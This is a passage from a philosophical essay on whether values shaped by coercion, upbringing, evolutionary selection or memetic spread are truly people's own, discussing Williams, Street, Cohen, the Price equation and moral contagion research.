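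The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints announced plural marriage, the marriage of one man to several women, as a doctrine in 1852, according to the Utah Education Network's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*. Congress made polygamy a felony in 1882. In 1887, it dissolved the Church as a corporation, confiscated its property and took the vote away from all women in Utah, according to a timeline from the New-York Historical Society. The Supreme Court upheld the 1887 law in May 1890, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints*. The Court had also just upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote to anyone who belonged to a church that taught plural marriage, even a man with only one wife.

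The Church's leaders resisted at first. In June they refused to sign a renunciation drafted by the US Secretary of State, according to a chronology in the Wilford Woodruff Papers. Later that month they quietly banned new plural marriages. In September the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, publicly renounced the practice in a statement known as the Manifesto. The New-York Historical Society says he did so because he feared the Church would otherwise be destroyed. In its own account, *Manifesto*, the Church attributes both the beginning and the end of plural marriage to revelation. Members at the time generally accepted this, according to a Church essay transcribed in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Gospel Topics Essay from the Church discusses post-manifesto polygamy* (2023). The Church later imposed strict penalties on polygamists, and Utah became a state in 1896, according to EBSCO's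 *Mormon Church Renounces Polygamy* (2023).

Most modern Mormons obey the ban on polygamy and also believe polygamy is wrong. Pew Research Center's *Mormons in America* (2012) reports that 86 per cent of the Mormons surveyed called it morally wrong. That was a larger share than disapproved of abortion, according to Religion News Service's *Polygamy's becoming more acceptable* (2017). The same article reports a 2016 survey of 1,155 Mormons, in which just under 15 per cent found polygamy acceptable.

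Congress threatened an earlier generation than the one that disapproves of polygamy today. Most likely, the threat changed what the leaders allowed, which changed how families lived, and later generations grew up in monogamous homes in a church that punished polygamists. Some believers in plural marriage also ended up in breakaway groups, so part of the shift may have come from people leaving the main church rather than changing their minds. No survey from 1890 exists to show how large each effect was.

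Suppose a Mormon woman grew up learning that polygamy is wrong, and she can study this history, question the rule and leave the Church. Her disapproval seems as much her own as any value people get from their upbringing. If the threats of the 1880s wronged anyone, they wronged other people. The reliability objection has more force, because Congress's power to seize the Church's property has no bearing on whether plural marriage is wrong. She may have good reasons of her own, perhaps about how wives fared in plural marriages, but the fact that her whole church now agrees with her adds little to them. A believer could reply that God worked through Congress, but she could have said the same if Congress had made polygamy compulsory.

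### Questions that nobody raises

Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that winning open disputes is only the most visible kind of power. A powerful group can also keep a dispute from arising, or shape what other people want so that they see nothing to complain about. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson concluded that US Steel hardly had to do anything, because its reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue.

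Nobody in Gary needed to threaten anyone, so the case may not meet Nozick's conditions for coercion. It is also only a partial example of power over values, since the residents presumably never came to like the smoke. But a child who never hears an adult suggest that the air could be cleaner may not think to want clean air.

It is hard to prove that power explains why particular people don't complain, because contented people don't complain either. Lukes appealed to what people would want if they could decide free of that power, but this is another idealization and has the usual problems. Crenson's method of comparing similar places is more convincing. Researchers can also look at what people start to ask for when the power over them weakens.

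### When power produces its own acceptance

Bernard Williams concentrated on one kind of belief, the belief that those in power are entitled to it. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, endorses what he calls the critical theory principle. If people accept a justification of coercive power, and that same power produced their acceptance, then their acceptance doesn't count in its favour. In an earlier book he imagined how people at the bottom of a hierarchy might work this out for themselves:

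1. They start out believing that their society distributes power and advantages justly.
2. They realize that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group, their instructors, trained them to.
3. They see that the instructors have the authority to teach this only if the system really is just, since their authority comes from the system.
4. They notice that there are good explanations of why the instructors believe in their own authority which don't require the system to be just.
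5. So the instructors' teaching gives them no reason to think that it is.

This supports doubt about the system, but Williams goes further and concludes that it is unjust. He relies on the axiom that power cannot justify itself. If the instructors' story was the system's only defence, then without that story the system is just some people controlling others for their own benefit.

The second step is the hardest to establish. Williams himself says it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Rulers may benefit from a belief they did not cause, and most beliefs have several causes. A peasant might accept the king partly because of the sermons he hears and partly because he remembers the last civil war. The argument applies to the sermons but not to his memories, which are evidence he did not get from the king's power.

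Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the principle as a ban on circular reasoning, in which people trust a source because that source told them to. He argues that people can fail the test without being victims of domination. Suppose citizens accept their government because its power over another group is part of an identity they are proud of. The government's coercive power has produced their acceptance without coercing them. If Aytac is right, the test is better for identifying unsupported beliefs than for identifying people who have been wronged.

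This helps with good values that spread by force. Forethought's examples include the abolition of slavery in many countries under British pressure and the embrace of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Williams's test does not imply that these values are mistaken or that people should give them up. A German schoolgirl in 1947 who favoured democracy only because the occupiers' textbooks recommended it had no good reason for her view yet, and her approval did nothing to justify the occupation. Her granddaughter can compare democracy with two German dictatorships, read its critics and help to vote a government out. Her view does not depend on the occupiers' word, so the third step of the argument does not apply to her.

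She can't treat the popularity of democracy as strong evidence for it. As Forethought points out, modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the war, and people would presumably find those values just as natural.

Parents and teachers have a great deal of power over children, and children have to go to school. Williams accepts that persuasion is a kind of power and that good teaching is often a benign form of seduction. He thinks that lessons in mathematics or geography pass his test because teachers have no obvious reason to teach them unless they are true, and because pupils learn something about how to check them. The belief that children should obey their parents does worse, because parents benefit when children hold it and a small child has little besides her parents' word to go on. As she grows up, she can see how other families live and judge how well her parents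 used their authority, but people in a fixed hierarchy may never get a similar chance.

Williams's instructors may be as sincere as any parent, so the important difference is whether the people under someone's power gain the means to judge that power for themselves.

### Discussion among unequals

Jürgen Habermas tried to describe a discussion that power could not distort, which he called the *ideal speech situation*. Everyone able to speak may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. No pressure from inside or outside the discussion may prevent anyone from doing so. If people could have accepted a belief under these conditions, its acceptance does not depend on anyone's improper power over them.

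Williams objects that the force of a good argument is also a kind of power, and that nobody can say in general, before a conversation starts, which kinds of power are improper. Another problem is that people may have nothing to say even when Habermas's conditions guarantee them a chance to speak. If Jayamma had attended a perfectly open meeting about wages at the kiln, she might not have thought of a complaint.

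The legal scholar Frank Michelman draws a similar contrast between argument among people who recognize one another as "equal in authority" and strategic politics, whose outcome is only "a vector sum in a field of forces". Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, thinks this makes the choice between them too easy, because people who act strategically can still cooperate and care about the common good. This is a fair point, so good will does not make unequal power harmless. A generous billionaire who funds most of the research on a moral question may tilt the debate as much as a selfish one.

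In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, Shapiro (2017) doubts that institutions can secure honest deliberation. Rules that encourage people to talk until they agree also reward whoever can hold out longest. A stubborn juror with time to spare can wear down eleven others who want to go home. In 2009 several Republican senators were interested in working with the White House on emissions, but backed away when Tea Party activists threatened to run challengers against them. Shapiro concludes that people with intense preferences and plenty of money will tend to capture deliberative bodies that have real power, while bodies without power can be ignored. He would rather have two strong parties argue in public and let voters choose.

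His examples are mostly about decisions, and the eleven jurors may be no more convinced than the prisoners in Korea were. Still, decisions about schools, laws and broadcasting affect which views the next generation hears, so whoever gains control of those decisions also gains some influence over values.

Shapiro's most encouraging example is the British House of Lords, which he thinks deliberated best after it lost most of its powers in 1911. The peers who kept attending were mainly public-spirited specialists, and many belonged to no party. The chamber became more partisan after a reform in 1999 restored some of its legitimacy. This suggests that people reason together better when they have less to gain by winning. However, the Lords is a single institution, and losing power may have improved its deliberation mainly by driving away people who wanted power.

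### Agreeing before anyone knows who is stronger

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a problem that arises even if two people, Alice and Bob, deliberate in good faith. They discuss a fair compromise about the future at a pace that suits them, while the competition between them goes on as fast as it can. Before they reach an agreement, it becomes clear that one of them will be vastly more influential. Both would have preferred to promise early on to treat each other with respect, whoever won, but once the outcome is clear, the winner no longer has the same reason to make that promise.

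Suppose, for illustration, that controlling all the resources is worth 100 to either Alice or Bob, controlling half is worth 70, and controlling none is worth 0. If each has an even chance of winning everything, the contest is worth 50 to each, so both prefer to split the resources equally. Once Alice's chance of winning rises above 70 per cent, the contest is worth more to her than an equal split. Bob can still offer her a larger share, but he has to accept less as her chance of winning rises. The opportunity for an equal agreement may therefore disappear well before anyone has won.

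They could hurry, but Christiano thinks a precise agreement made in haste might be far from what slower discussion would have produced. He suggests that they agree only on something minimal, such as staying ignorant of the result until they have negotiated properly. They could also promise to divide the resources later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who won. He also suggests that a victorious Alice could use advanced technology to simulate a world in which Bob had won. If she did this well enough, she could not be sure that she wasn't in a simulation that a victorious Bob was running to decide how generously to treat her. Christiano admits that these ideas are weird and that he has no real solution, but he worries more about persuasion.

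People's values can be their own even when power is unequal. Children learn from far stronger parents, and two equally powerful propagandists could corrupt each other's values. It matters more whether the stronger party can punish people for what they believe, control what they hear, or decide which questions come up. Formal limits on these uses of power may not be enough if the inequality is very large, since the people of Gary kept quiet without US Steel having to act. Alice could be ten times as rich as Bob without making his values any less his own, provided that he would lose nothing by disagreeing with her and has plenty to read that she didn't pay for. When they divide the resources, however, he will need either comparable strength or a promise she made before she knew she would win.

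## Whether values shaped by evolution are imposed

Parents, teachers and rulers all shape dispositions that people already have. Children usually dislike pain and like people who are kind to them without being taught to. Humans have these dispositions largely because ancestors who had them left more descendants, and that has no obvious connection with whether pain is really bad or kindness really good. If a value is imposed whenever the process that produces it does not depend on the value's merits, then the values people start with may be more thoroughly imposed than any they acquire later.

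### Debunking arguments

A *debunking argument* says that a belief is unjustified because its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth about such matters.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A belief chosen by tossing a coin is unjustified even if it happens to be true. But such a process undermines a belief only if it explains the belief fully enough to leave no room for good reasons. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonizing skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease first gave him the idea, he may have later found good reasons for it and kept believing it because of them. Debunking arguments are therefore most powerful against beliefs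 that rest on intuition alone, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself.

Some philosophers use these arguments against particular opponents. Most people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Joshua Greene suggests that humans evolved an aversion to killing at close quarters because that kind of violence is ancient, while killing at a distance is too recent to arouse the same response. He and Peter Singer think this explanation undermines the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, and supports utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible.

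Kahane replies that concern for other people has an evolutionary explanation too, so an egoist could use the same argument against utilitarians. Singer answers that selection favours concern for relatives and for people who help in return, but cannot explain the impartial concern that utilitarians recommend. But impartial concern seems to be an extension of partial concern. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. It would be odd to tell him to count all the grass in the world, because if counting his own is pointless, so is counting the rest.

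### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies the argument to all values. Its target is realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street starts from judgments found in many cultures, for example that people have reason to stay alive, put their own children before strangers and return favours. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants.

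Street argues that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a felt pull to protect one's young, and that these tendencies influenced the judgments people later learned to make and question. She does not claim that genes fix people's opinions. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, people would presumably judge infanticide very differently.

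Realists must either deny or accept that selection had some relation to the truth about value. If they deny it, trusting our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. A realist could answer that people have been correcting their values for thousands of years by reflecting on them. Street replies that reflecting on values means judging some of them by others, and if most of them were wrong to begin with, the ones we judge by are likely to be wrong too.

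Realists who accept a relation between evolutionary pressures and truths about value can say that grasping those truths helped our ancestors to survive. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Noticing a fire helps an animal because fires burn, but it is much less clear how noticing an independent fact that parents ought to feed their children would help anyone. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt a pull to feed their children did so, and more of those children survived. A similar explanation works for the tendency to treat outsiders badly, which many people now reject, and realists who reject it can hardly explain it as a perception of the truth.

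Some realists argue that selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail. A more common reply is that our values could be roughly right even if none of our ancestors detected a moral fact. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection leads creatures to value what helps them survive, it would also lead them to value some things that are good.

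Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues similarly from a single claim, roughly that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection led people toward correct views about value by making them pursue pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, people probably are badly wrong about value, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

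These replies show that realism is consistent with evolution, but they give little independent reason to trust our values. Selection would have produced the belief that survival is good, for example, whether or not it was true. Realists can point out that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on some beliefs about the physical world. But we can't explain how eyesight evolved without referring to real fires and predators, while we can explain why people value survival without assuming that survival is good.

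Other critics question how much evolution explains. Isserow, in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, argues that we lack the evidence to decide between accounts of moral evolution that would undermine moral knowledge and those that would not, though this uncertainty might itself be a reason for scepticism. Showing that some tendency spread by chance and not because it was useful would not help realists, since chance is no better guide to the truth. Michael Klenk argues that the evolutionary story is less of a problem for realists than the question of how anyone could know about moral properties that exist independently of minds and have no effects on anything. Street also says that the dilemma does not depend on Darwin's theory, since any good scientific explanation of our values that leaves out moral facts would raise it.

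According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, a common objection to Street's argument is that it would count equally against realism about reasons for belief. The view that reasons depend on people's attitudes is harder to accept for belief than for action. Street thinks the dilemma probably does extend to belief.

### If there is no truth to miss

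Debunking arguments about value are versions of the reliability objection, so, as Kahane points out, they have force only if there are truths about value for a process to miss. Oddly, this means someone might have to give up an ethical view when they become a realist about value, and could take it back if they stopped being one. Richard Joyce thinks that moral claims purport to be objective and that evolution therefore leaves them unjustified, but that people may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

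Street's solution is to reject realism. On one view Street describes, what someone has reason to do depends on which of her judgments would survive scrutiny in the light of the others, "however we originally came to have them". Street also classes Peter Railton's view as antirealist. On that view, a person's good is what she would want to want if she had full information. Idealizing subjectivists, who hold views like these, can therefore accept almost any account of how evolution shaped people.

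But a view that ignores where values come from gives no grounds for objecting to what the dean did to Beth, whose implanted values support one another. Antirealists who think something went wrong with Beth's values must rely on the ownership objection and explain why it does not also apply to evolved values.

The brainwashers changed the mind of an existing woman, whereas natural selection changes what a population values mainly by affecting who is born. Similarly, a choir that admits only people who can sing in tune will be full of good singers, though the auditions taught nobody to sing. Street accepts that selection explains patterns across a population but not why a particular person makes a particular judgment. Louise Hanson argued in 2017 that if selection explains our moral beliefs, the way it does so has no bearing on whether they are justified. In a student thesis, *Quantification,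 Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, Arjomand (2026) replies that selection is part of what causes each individual to have the moral beliefs she has rather than others.

Arjomand may be right, since a woman's genes affect what she comes to care about, and she has those genes partly because of selection. That would support the reliability objection, but it gives less support to the ownership objection, because selection did not override anything she already valued. Like selection, Plum's random radio signals had no author, but in the strong version of that case they replaced values that a living man already held.

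Evolution also gave people much of what they use to question their values, including curiosity, sympathy and the ability to reason. Some evolved emotions make this questioning harder. A jealous husband, for example, may be unable to consider that his wife is telling the truth. But the problem then is jealousy's present effect on his judgment, which would be just as serious if he had learned his jealousy from films. So the ownership objection does not apply to evolved values in general, though it may apply to particular ones that stop people from thinking.

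### Convictions owed to an upbringing

Evolution gave similar starting values to nearly everyone, whereas upbringing gives people different ones. This makes it easier to see what is troubling about owing a conviction to an accident. G. A. Cohen, in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), imagines identical twins separated at birth. One grew up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to answer them. Then each realizes that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had changed places. Cohen, who grew up in a communist home in Montreal, had the same worry about his own belief in equality. He put the problem as an argument:

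1. It is irrational to believe one thing and not its rival if you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival belief.
3. Many people can see that they hold a conviction because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who disagree.
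4. So those convictions are irrational.

The argument does not apply to someone who grew up believing that the earth is round, because she has much better grounds for her belief than people who think it is flat have for theirs. Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, but he could not see what was wrong with it, and he remained an egalitarian.

Martijn Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, says that Cohen confuses what first caused a belief with what sustains it. People can reflect on what their parents taught them, as David Hume did when he gave up his Presbyterian faith, and those who keep a belief usually think they have the better arguments. This is true, but Cohen had allowed for it. Both sisters have reflected, and each thinks her own arguments are better. Their different upbringings still seem to best explain why they disagree about whose arguments are better.

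Vavova's answer is more promising. Suppose you take part in an experiment and come away convinced that pets help chronically ill patients. The researchers then tell you that they showed half the participants subliminal messages to make them read the data that way, but will not say which half you were in. You need to set aside the disputed belief, and your arguments for it, and ask whether you have good reason to think you made a mistake. This means you cannot argue that, since pets do help, you must have read the data correctly. You do have good reason to think you made a mistake, because there was an even chance that the researchers had tampered with your judgment.

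Cohen also had such a reason if he considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy. The students at one university had to be wrong, and he had no independent grounds for thinking it was those at Harvard. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard's students were much more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher.

Vavova rejects a stricter rule that people should doubt any belief unless they have independent reason to think themselves *reliable* about it. Under that rule, someone whose every belief rested on a single conviction would have to give up all of them, since he would have no independent way to check that conviction. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes intermediate "gray cases", in which learning about an accidental influence on a belief gives someone a reason to investigate further but not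 to abandon it.

We can apply Vavova's rule to evolved values one at a time. Members of rival groups each tend to feel that their own group matters more. If they mean this as an objective truth, they cannot all be right, so each has good reason to suspect a bias. It is harder to find a similar reason to doubt that agony is bad. Nearly everyone agrees that it is, though this does not prove it, since everyone could share the same bias. But to look for independent evidence that agony is not bad, we would have to set aside so many of our beliefs about value that we could hardly judge the evidence.

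### The argument from overreach

Someone who worries about future competition between values might want to say that selection always produces values people should reject. The trouble is that selection also produced the values of the person who is worried:

1. Selection disqualifies the values it produces.
2. Selection produced all our starting values, including those we use to judge whether a process is a good one.
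3. So we have nothing left to judge with.

We would then have no basis for saying that selection disqualifies anything, since that is itself a judgment about which processes are good.

Selection may not have produced all our starting values. Kahane finds it extremely implausible that every belief about value has a straightforward evolutionary explanation, because such beliefs vary so much within and between cultures. But culture shapes people who already have evolved dispositions, and cultures also compete with one another. Even if selection didn't shape some of our values, those values might not be enough to live by. Kahane suspects that an ethics free of evolutionary influence would be stranger than anything utilitarians have proposed and might not even treat well-being as important.

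We could instead give up the claim that selection disqualifies the values it produces. The ownership objection gives little support to such a sweeping claim anyway. But that would make it harder to object to selection in the future. For example, a sect's members might care more about having many children than about anything else. They bring their children up gently, answer their questions and let them leave the sect. Most stay, and after five hundred years almost everyone on earth shares the sect's values. Nobody has manipulated or threatened anyone, but many people would still be uneasy about this result.

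A narrower claim about selection still supports part of that unease. Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, says that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude leaves open whether the attitude is justified. But if people would have held the attitude whether or not it was justified, the explanation does show that its popularity is no evidence for it. Likewise, the sect's eventual majority would be no evidence that it had been right about children. On this narrower claim, people can keep their own evolved values, as long as they don't defend them by pointing out that everyone has them.

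Another way to avoid the conclusion is to treat inherited values as a starting point that needs no justification. People have to begin somewhere, and they can rely on what they already value until they find a specific reason to doubt it. This view fits Vavova's rule and the "default-and-challenge" approach to ownership. It may seem to protect Beth too, since she could call her implanted values her starting point. But she had other values before, and the dean's interference with them gives her a specific reason to doubt the implanted ones.

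Jojo, the dictator's son, is a harder case because he never had any other values. The best answer is that the values someone starts with have only provisional standing, and lose it if they leave her unable to correct them. Most people inherit values that conflict enough that they can use some to correct others. For example, sympathy for a suffering stranger can lead someone to question her loyalty to the group that hurt him. Jojo's upbringing left him no way to correct his values like this.

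This seems to be the best reply to the argument from overreach, but it gives no reason to resist future selection, because our descendants will have a starting point too.

### Selection that has yet to happen

The remaining option is to object only to selection that acts after people have begun to reflect on their values, since earlier selection could not have interfered with any reflection. People now argue about whether it is wrong to eat animals. If everyone ends up accepting meat-eating only because meat-eaters had larger families, those arguments will have made no difference to what people came to believe.

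It is hard to say when this objection should begin to apply. People have reflected on their values for thousands of years, and selection among those values has continued throughout. Religions, for example, have spread through conquest and high birth rates as well as through persuasion. If all selection since Socrates disqualified the values it favoured, we would have to reject many modern values, and the argument from overreach would apply again.

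Objecting only to selection from today onward would avoid this, but it would also favour the present. A Roman philosopher who objected to all further selection would have been protecting an outlook that accepted slavery. People a thousand years from now may think of the selection still to come as the process that gave them their starting values, as we think of past selection.

The objection would be more principled if it depended on how selection affects people's ability to reflect, rather than on when the selection happens. Suppose that two ancient cities disagreed about slavery, and the debate ended because one destroyed the other. The victory gave no support to the victors' view, no matter how long ago it happened. People who later inherit that view have a reason to reopen the question, as in Yarandi's gray cases, but they need not reject the view just because of how it won. By the same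 standard, future selection is objectionable if it would leave nobody able or willing to reopen such questions. The sect could have this effect without changing anyone's mind, if eventually nobody was left who cared enough about anything else to argue for it.

We can also treat past and future selection differently even if past selection was no better. We can still prevent future selection, but reversing the effects of past selection would mean replacing the values of people now alive, as the dean replaced Beth's.

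People may also want their own values to last. A woman who loves wild forests can reasonably hope that her descendants will love them too, and she can take her grandchildren walking in the woods. But if selection eventually produces people who are indifferent to forests and can still think about what they might be missing, their indifference will be as much their own as her love is hers.

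## Selection among values while people reflect

The imaginary sect that cares most about having many children would not need a big advantage to take over a population. Suppose that it starts with a tenth of the people, and that believers raise 2.2 children per couple while everyone else raises 2. Every child adopts her parents' view, and nobody ever changes her mind. The ratio of believers to non-believers starts at one to nine and grows by 10 per cent each generation, so over fifty generations it grows by a factor of about 117. There are then about 13 believers for every non-believer, which makes them about 93 per cent of the population.

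A *selection pressure* is a systematic tendency for some values to gain holders or power for reasons other than their merit. In the sect's case it acts through births, but it can also act through departures. If everyone who doubts a church's teaching stops attending, the congregation becomes more devout on average, even though no member has become more devout. The believers' values can still be their own. But people trying to work out together what to value want the answer to depend on the reasons they find rather than on the sect's birth rate.

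Believers who begin as 10 per cent of the population become half of it after about 23 generations. Beginning as 1 per cent only roughly doubles the time, to about 48 generations. So even an almost unanimous population may not stay that way.

Changes of mind make much more difference. If 5 per cent of the believers' children give up the view in each generation, and nobody joins, the believers level off at 45 per cent of the population. If 10 per cent give it up, the believers' share shrinks, because having a tenth more children doesn't quite make up for losing a tenth of them. A modest, steady flow of people changing their minds can therefore outweigh a considerable advantage in births. Unfortunately, this also means selection favours groups that are good at keeping their children from leaving.

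The Amish have grown from several thousand people in 1900 to several hundred thousand today with very few converts, because they have large families and most of their children stay. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) contrasts Catholicism, which prohibits birth control, with Shakerism, which forbade its members to have children. The Shakers could grow only by converting people or taking in other people's children, and they have almost died out. Their decline is not evidence that they were wrong about celibacy. But Tomasik regards such cases as exceptions and thinks selection through births has little effect on most human values at present.

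### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate changes in who leaves successors from all other changes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains the result, which applies to anything one can measure in two successive groups:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

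- *z* is the characteristic of interest in one member of the first group. Here it is 1 if a person holds some value and 0 if she does not.
- *z̄* is the average of *z*, so it is the share of people who hold the value, and *Δz̄* is the change in that share from the first group to the second.
- *w* is a person's relative fitness, meaning the number of successors she leaves divided by the average number. The average of *w* is therefore always 1.
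- *Δz*, without the bar, is the difference between a person's successors and herself. It is 0 if they share her value.
- *E* means the average over everyone in the first group.
- *Cov(w, z)* is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the average of *w* times *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if people who hold the value leave more successors than people who don't.

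The equation follows from these definitions. Each person contributes to the second group in proportion to *w*, and her successors have the value *z* + *Δz*, so the new average is E(wz) + E(wΔz). The change in the average is this minus the old average, E(z). Because the average of *w* is 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is called the *selection* term. The remaining term, E(wΔz), is the *transmission* term, which Gardner describes as covering everything that is not selection.

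On two imaginary islands, half the people hold a value and half do not. On both, the share who hold it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation. On East Island, people who hold the value leave 1.5 successors each and the others leave 0.5, and successors hold the value only if their predecessors did, in which case they always do. On West Island, everyone leaves one successor, but half of the successors who would not have held the value are persuaded to hold it.

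| | East Island | West Island |
|---|---|---|
| Successors left by each holder of 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Successors left by each holder of 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the zeros' successors who hold 1 | None | Half |
| Selection term, Cov(w, z) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Transmission term, E(w Δz) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Change in the average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On East Island, the average of *w* times *z* is half of 1.5, or 0.75. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 times 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.25, so selection accounts for the whole change. On West Island, *w* is the same for everyone, so the covariance is 0. A quarter of the lines of succession move from 0 to 1, which gives a transmission term of 0.25.

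The equation doesn't show whether reflection worked on West Island, because it doesn't show why people there changed their minds. A sound argument or a catchy song may have persuaded them. Either would produce a transmission term of 0.25, because the term measures only how far successors differ from their predecessors. A population can therefore have a small selection term without having learned anything.

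The split also depends on what counts as a successor. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) applies the equation to culture by counting the people someone influences as their successors. On West Island, holders of 1 influenced everyone who changed their mind, so each holder of 1 has 1.5 successors and each holder of 0 has 0.5. The entire change then counts as selection, although what happened on the island is the same. Counting by descent seems more useful for questions about reflection because it separates changes of mind from changes in who is in the population, but neither method distinguishes the argument from the song.

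Nettle also shows that different causes can produce the same trend. He simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In the first version, singers with simple, predictable songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the difficult parts. In the third, singers with *complicated* songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The average song became simpler at much the same rate in all three versions, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, neither simplicity nor complexity in the second, and complexity in the third. Similarly, if a society becomes steadily more tolerant over a century, we can't tell from the trend alone whether tolerant people persuaded others, had more children, or had fewer children but persuaded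 more than enough people to make up for it.

### What spreads and why

Ideas also compete for attention. *Memetic selection* is selection among ideas by how well they spread from mind to mind. Tomasik describes ideas as adapting to human brains, including people's tastes, pleasures and desire for accurate beliefs. Good evidence can therefore help an idea spread, but the worry is how much its spread also depends on other things, such as whether it suits people's tastes.

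Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied whether language that is both moral and emotional spreads more widely. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and used word lists to count moral-emotional words such as "hate". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. Words that were moral but not emotional had no significant association with retweets on gun control or same-sex marriage, and only a small one on climate change. On gun control and climate change, the association between moral-emotional words and retweets was stronger among people who shared the tweet author's politics.

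Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of them, and in one of those the association disappeared after they controlled for other factors, such as the author's number of followers. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In five of the six collections, this count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. People don't share tweets because of these letters, so the result suggests that correlations in such large, messy datasets are weak evidence about why people share things.

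Later results favour the original finding, though with a smaller effect. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, ran a replication on 849,266 messages, using a method fixed in advance, and found 15 per cent more sharing per word. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the figure was 12 per cent, with a plausible range from 6 to 19. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, reanalysed nine of the disputed data sets, using a language model to judge the moral content of each tweet. They found a significant effect in seven, but its size depended heavily on the method. For gun control, moral content was not associated with more retweets when they measured it with word lists, but was associated with 3.7 times as many when they used the model's judgments.

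So messages with moral-emotional language are probably shared more widely, but nobody knows how much more. Sharing a message is also very different from adopting a value. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of over 1.2 million posts linking to Change.org petitions. The study found that outrage helped petitions spread but did not always get people to sign them. Strong language is also not always a substitute for reasons, since anger is a fitting response to a massacre, just as grief was a fitting response to the speech about a famine.

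The evidence makes it more likely that people will hear some arguments much more often than others that are just as good, because wording may affect how far a message travels. Even a perfectly fair-minded person can weigh only the arguments that reach her, so memetic selection can influence her conclusions without making her less rational.

Discussion can counteract this. Nettle considers populist policies that appeal to people on first hearing but not after sustained argument. Whether such a policy spreads depends on how many reasoned conversations people have for every sound bite they hear. This suggests that whether people still hold a view after hearing the best replies to it is a better sign of its merit than its popularity. The sign is imperfect because people can be stubborn, and because a view will also seem to survive the replies in a group that expels everyone who finds them convincing.

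### Ideas that people cannot leave

Forethought lists several "blockers" that could keep humanity from a very good future even if people would have agreed on the right values under reasonably good conditions. One is that evolutionary forces, rather than anyone's choice, might determine the long-term future. This could happen even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. The believers in large families, for example, needed only to start as a small minority and grow without anyone intervening.

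Another blocker is a false belief about the facts that spreads better than the truth. Forethought suggests that some ideas might be so potent that anyone who considers them is very likely to adopt them. If such an idea also discouraged any further change, it would be an "epistemic black hole" that people could easily fall into but never leave.

An idea of this kind wouldn't have to be especially attractive to spread. Suppose that each year only 1 per cent of the people who don't hold it adopt it, but nobody ever gives it up. After a century, 63 per cent of the population will hold it, and after three centuries, 95 per cent. If a more appealing idea is adopted by 10 per cent of outsiders each year, but 10 per cent of its holders give it up, it will never spread beyond half the population. Over long periods, people's inability to give up an idea can matter more than their eagerness to adopt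 it.

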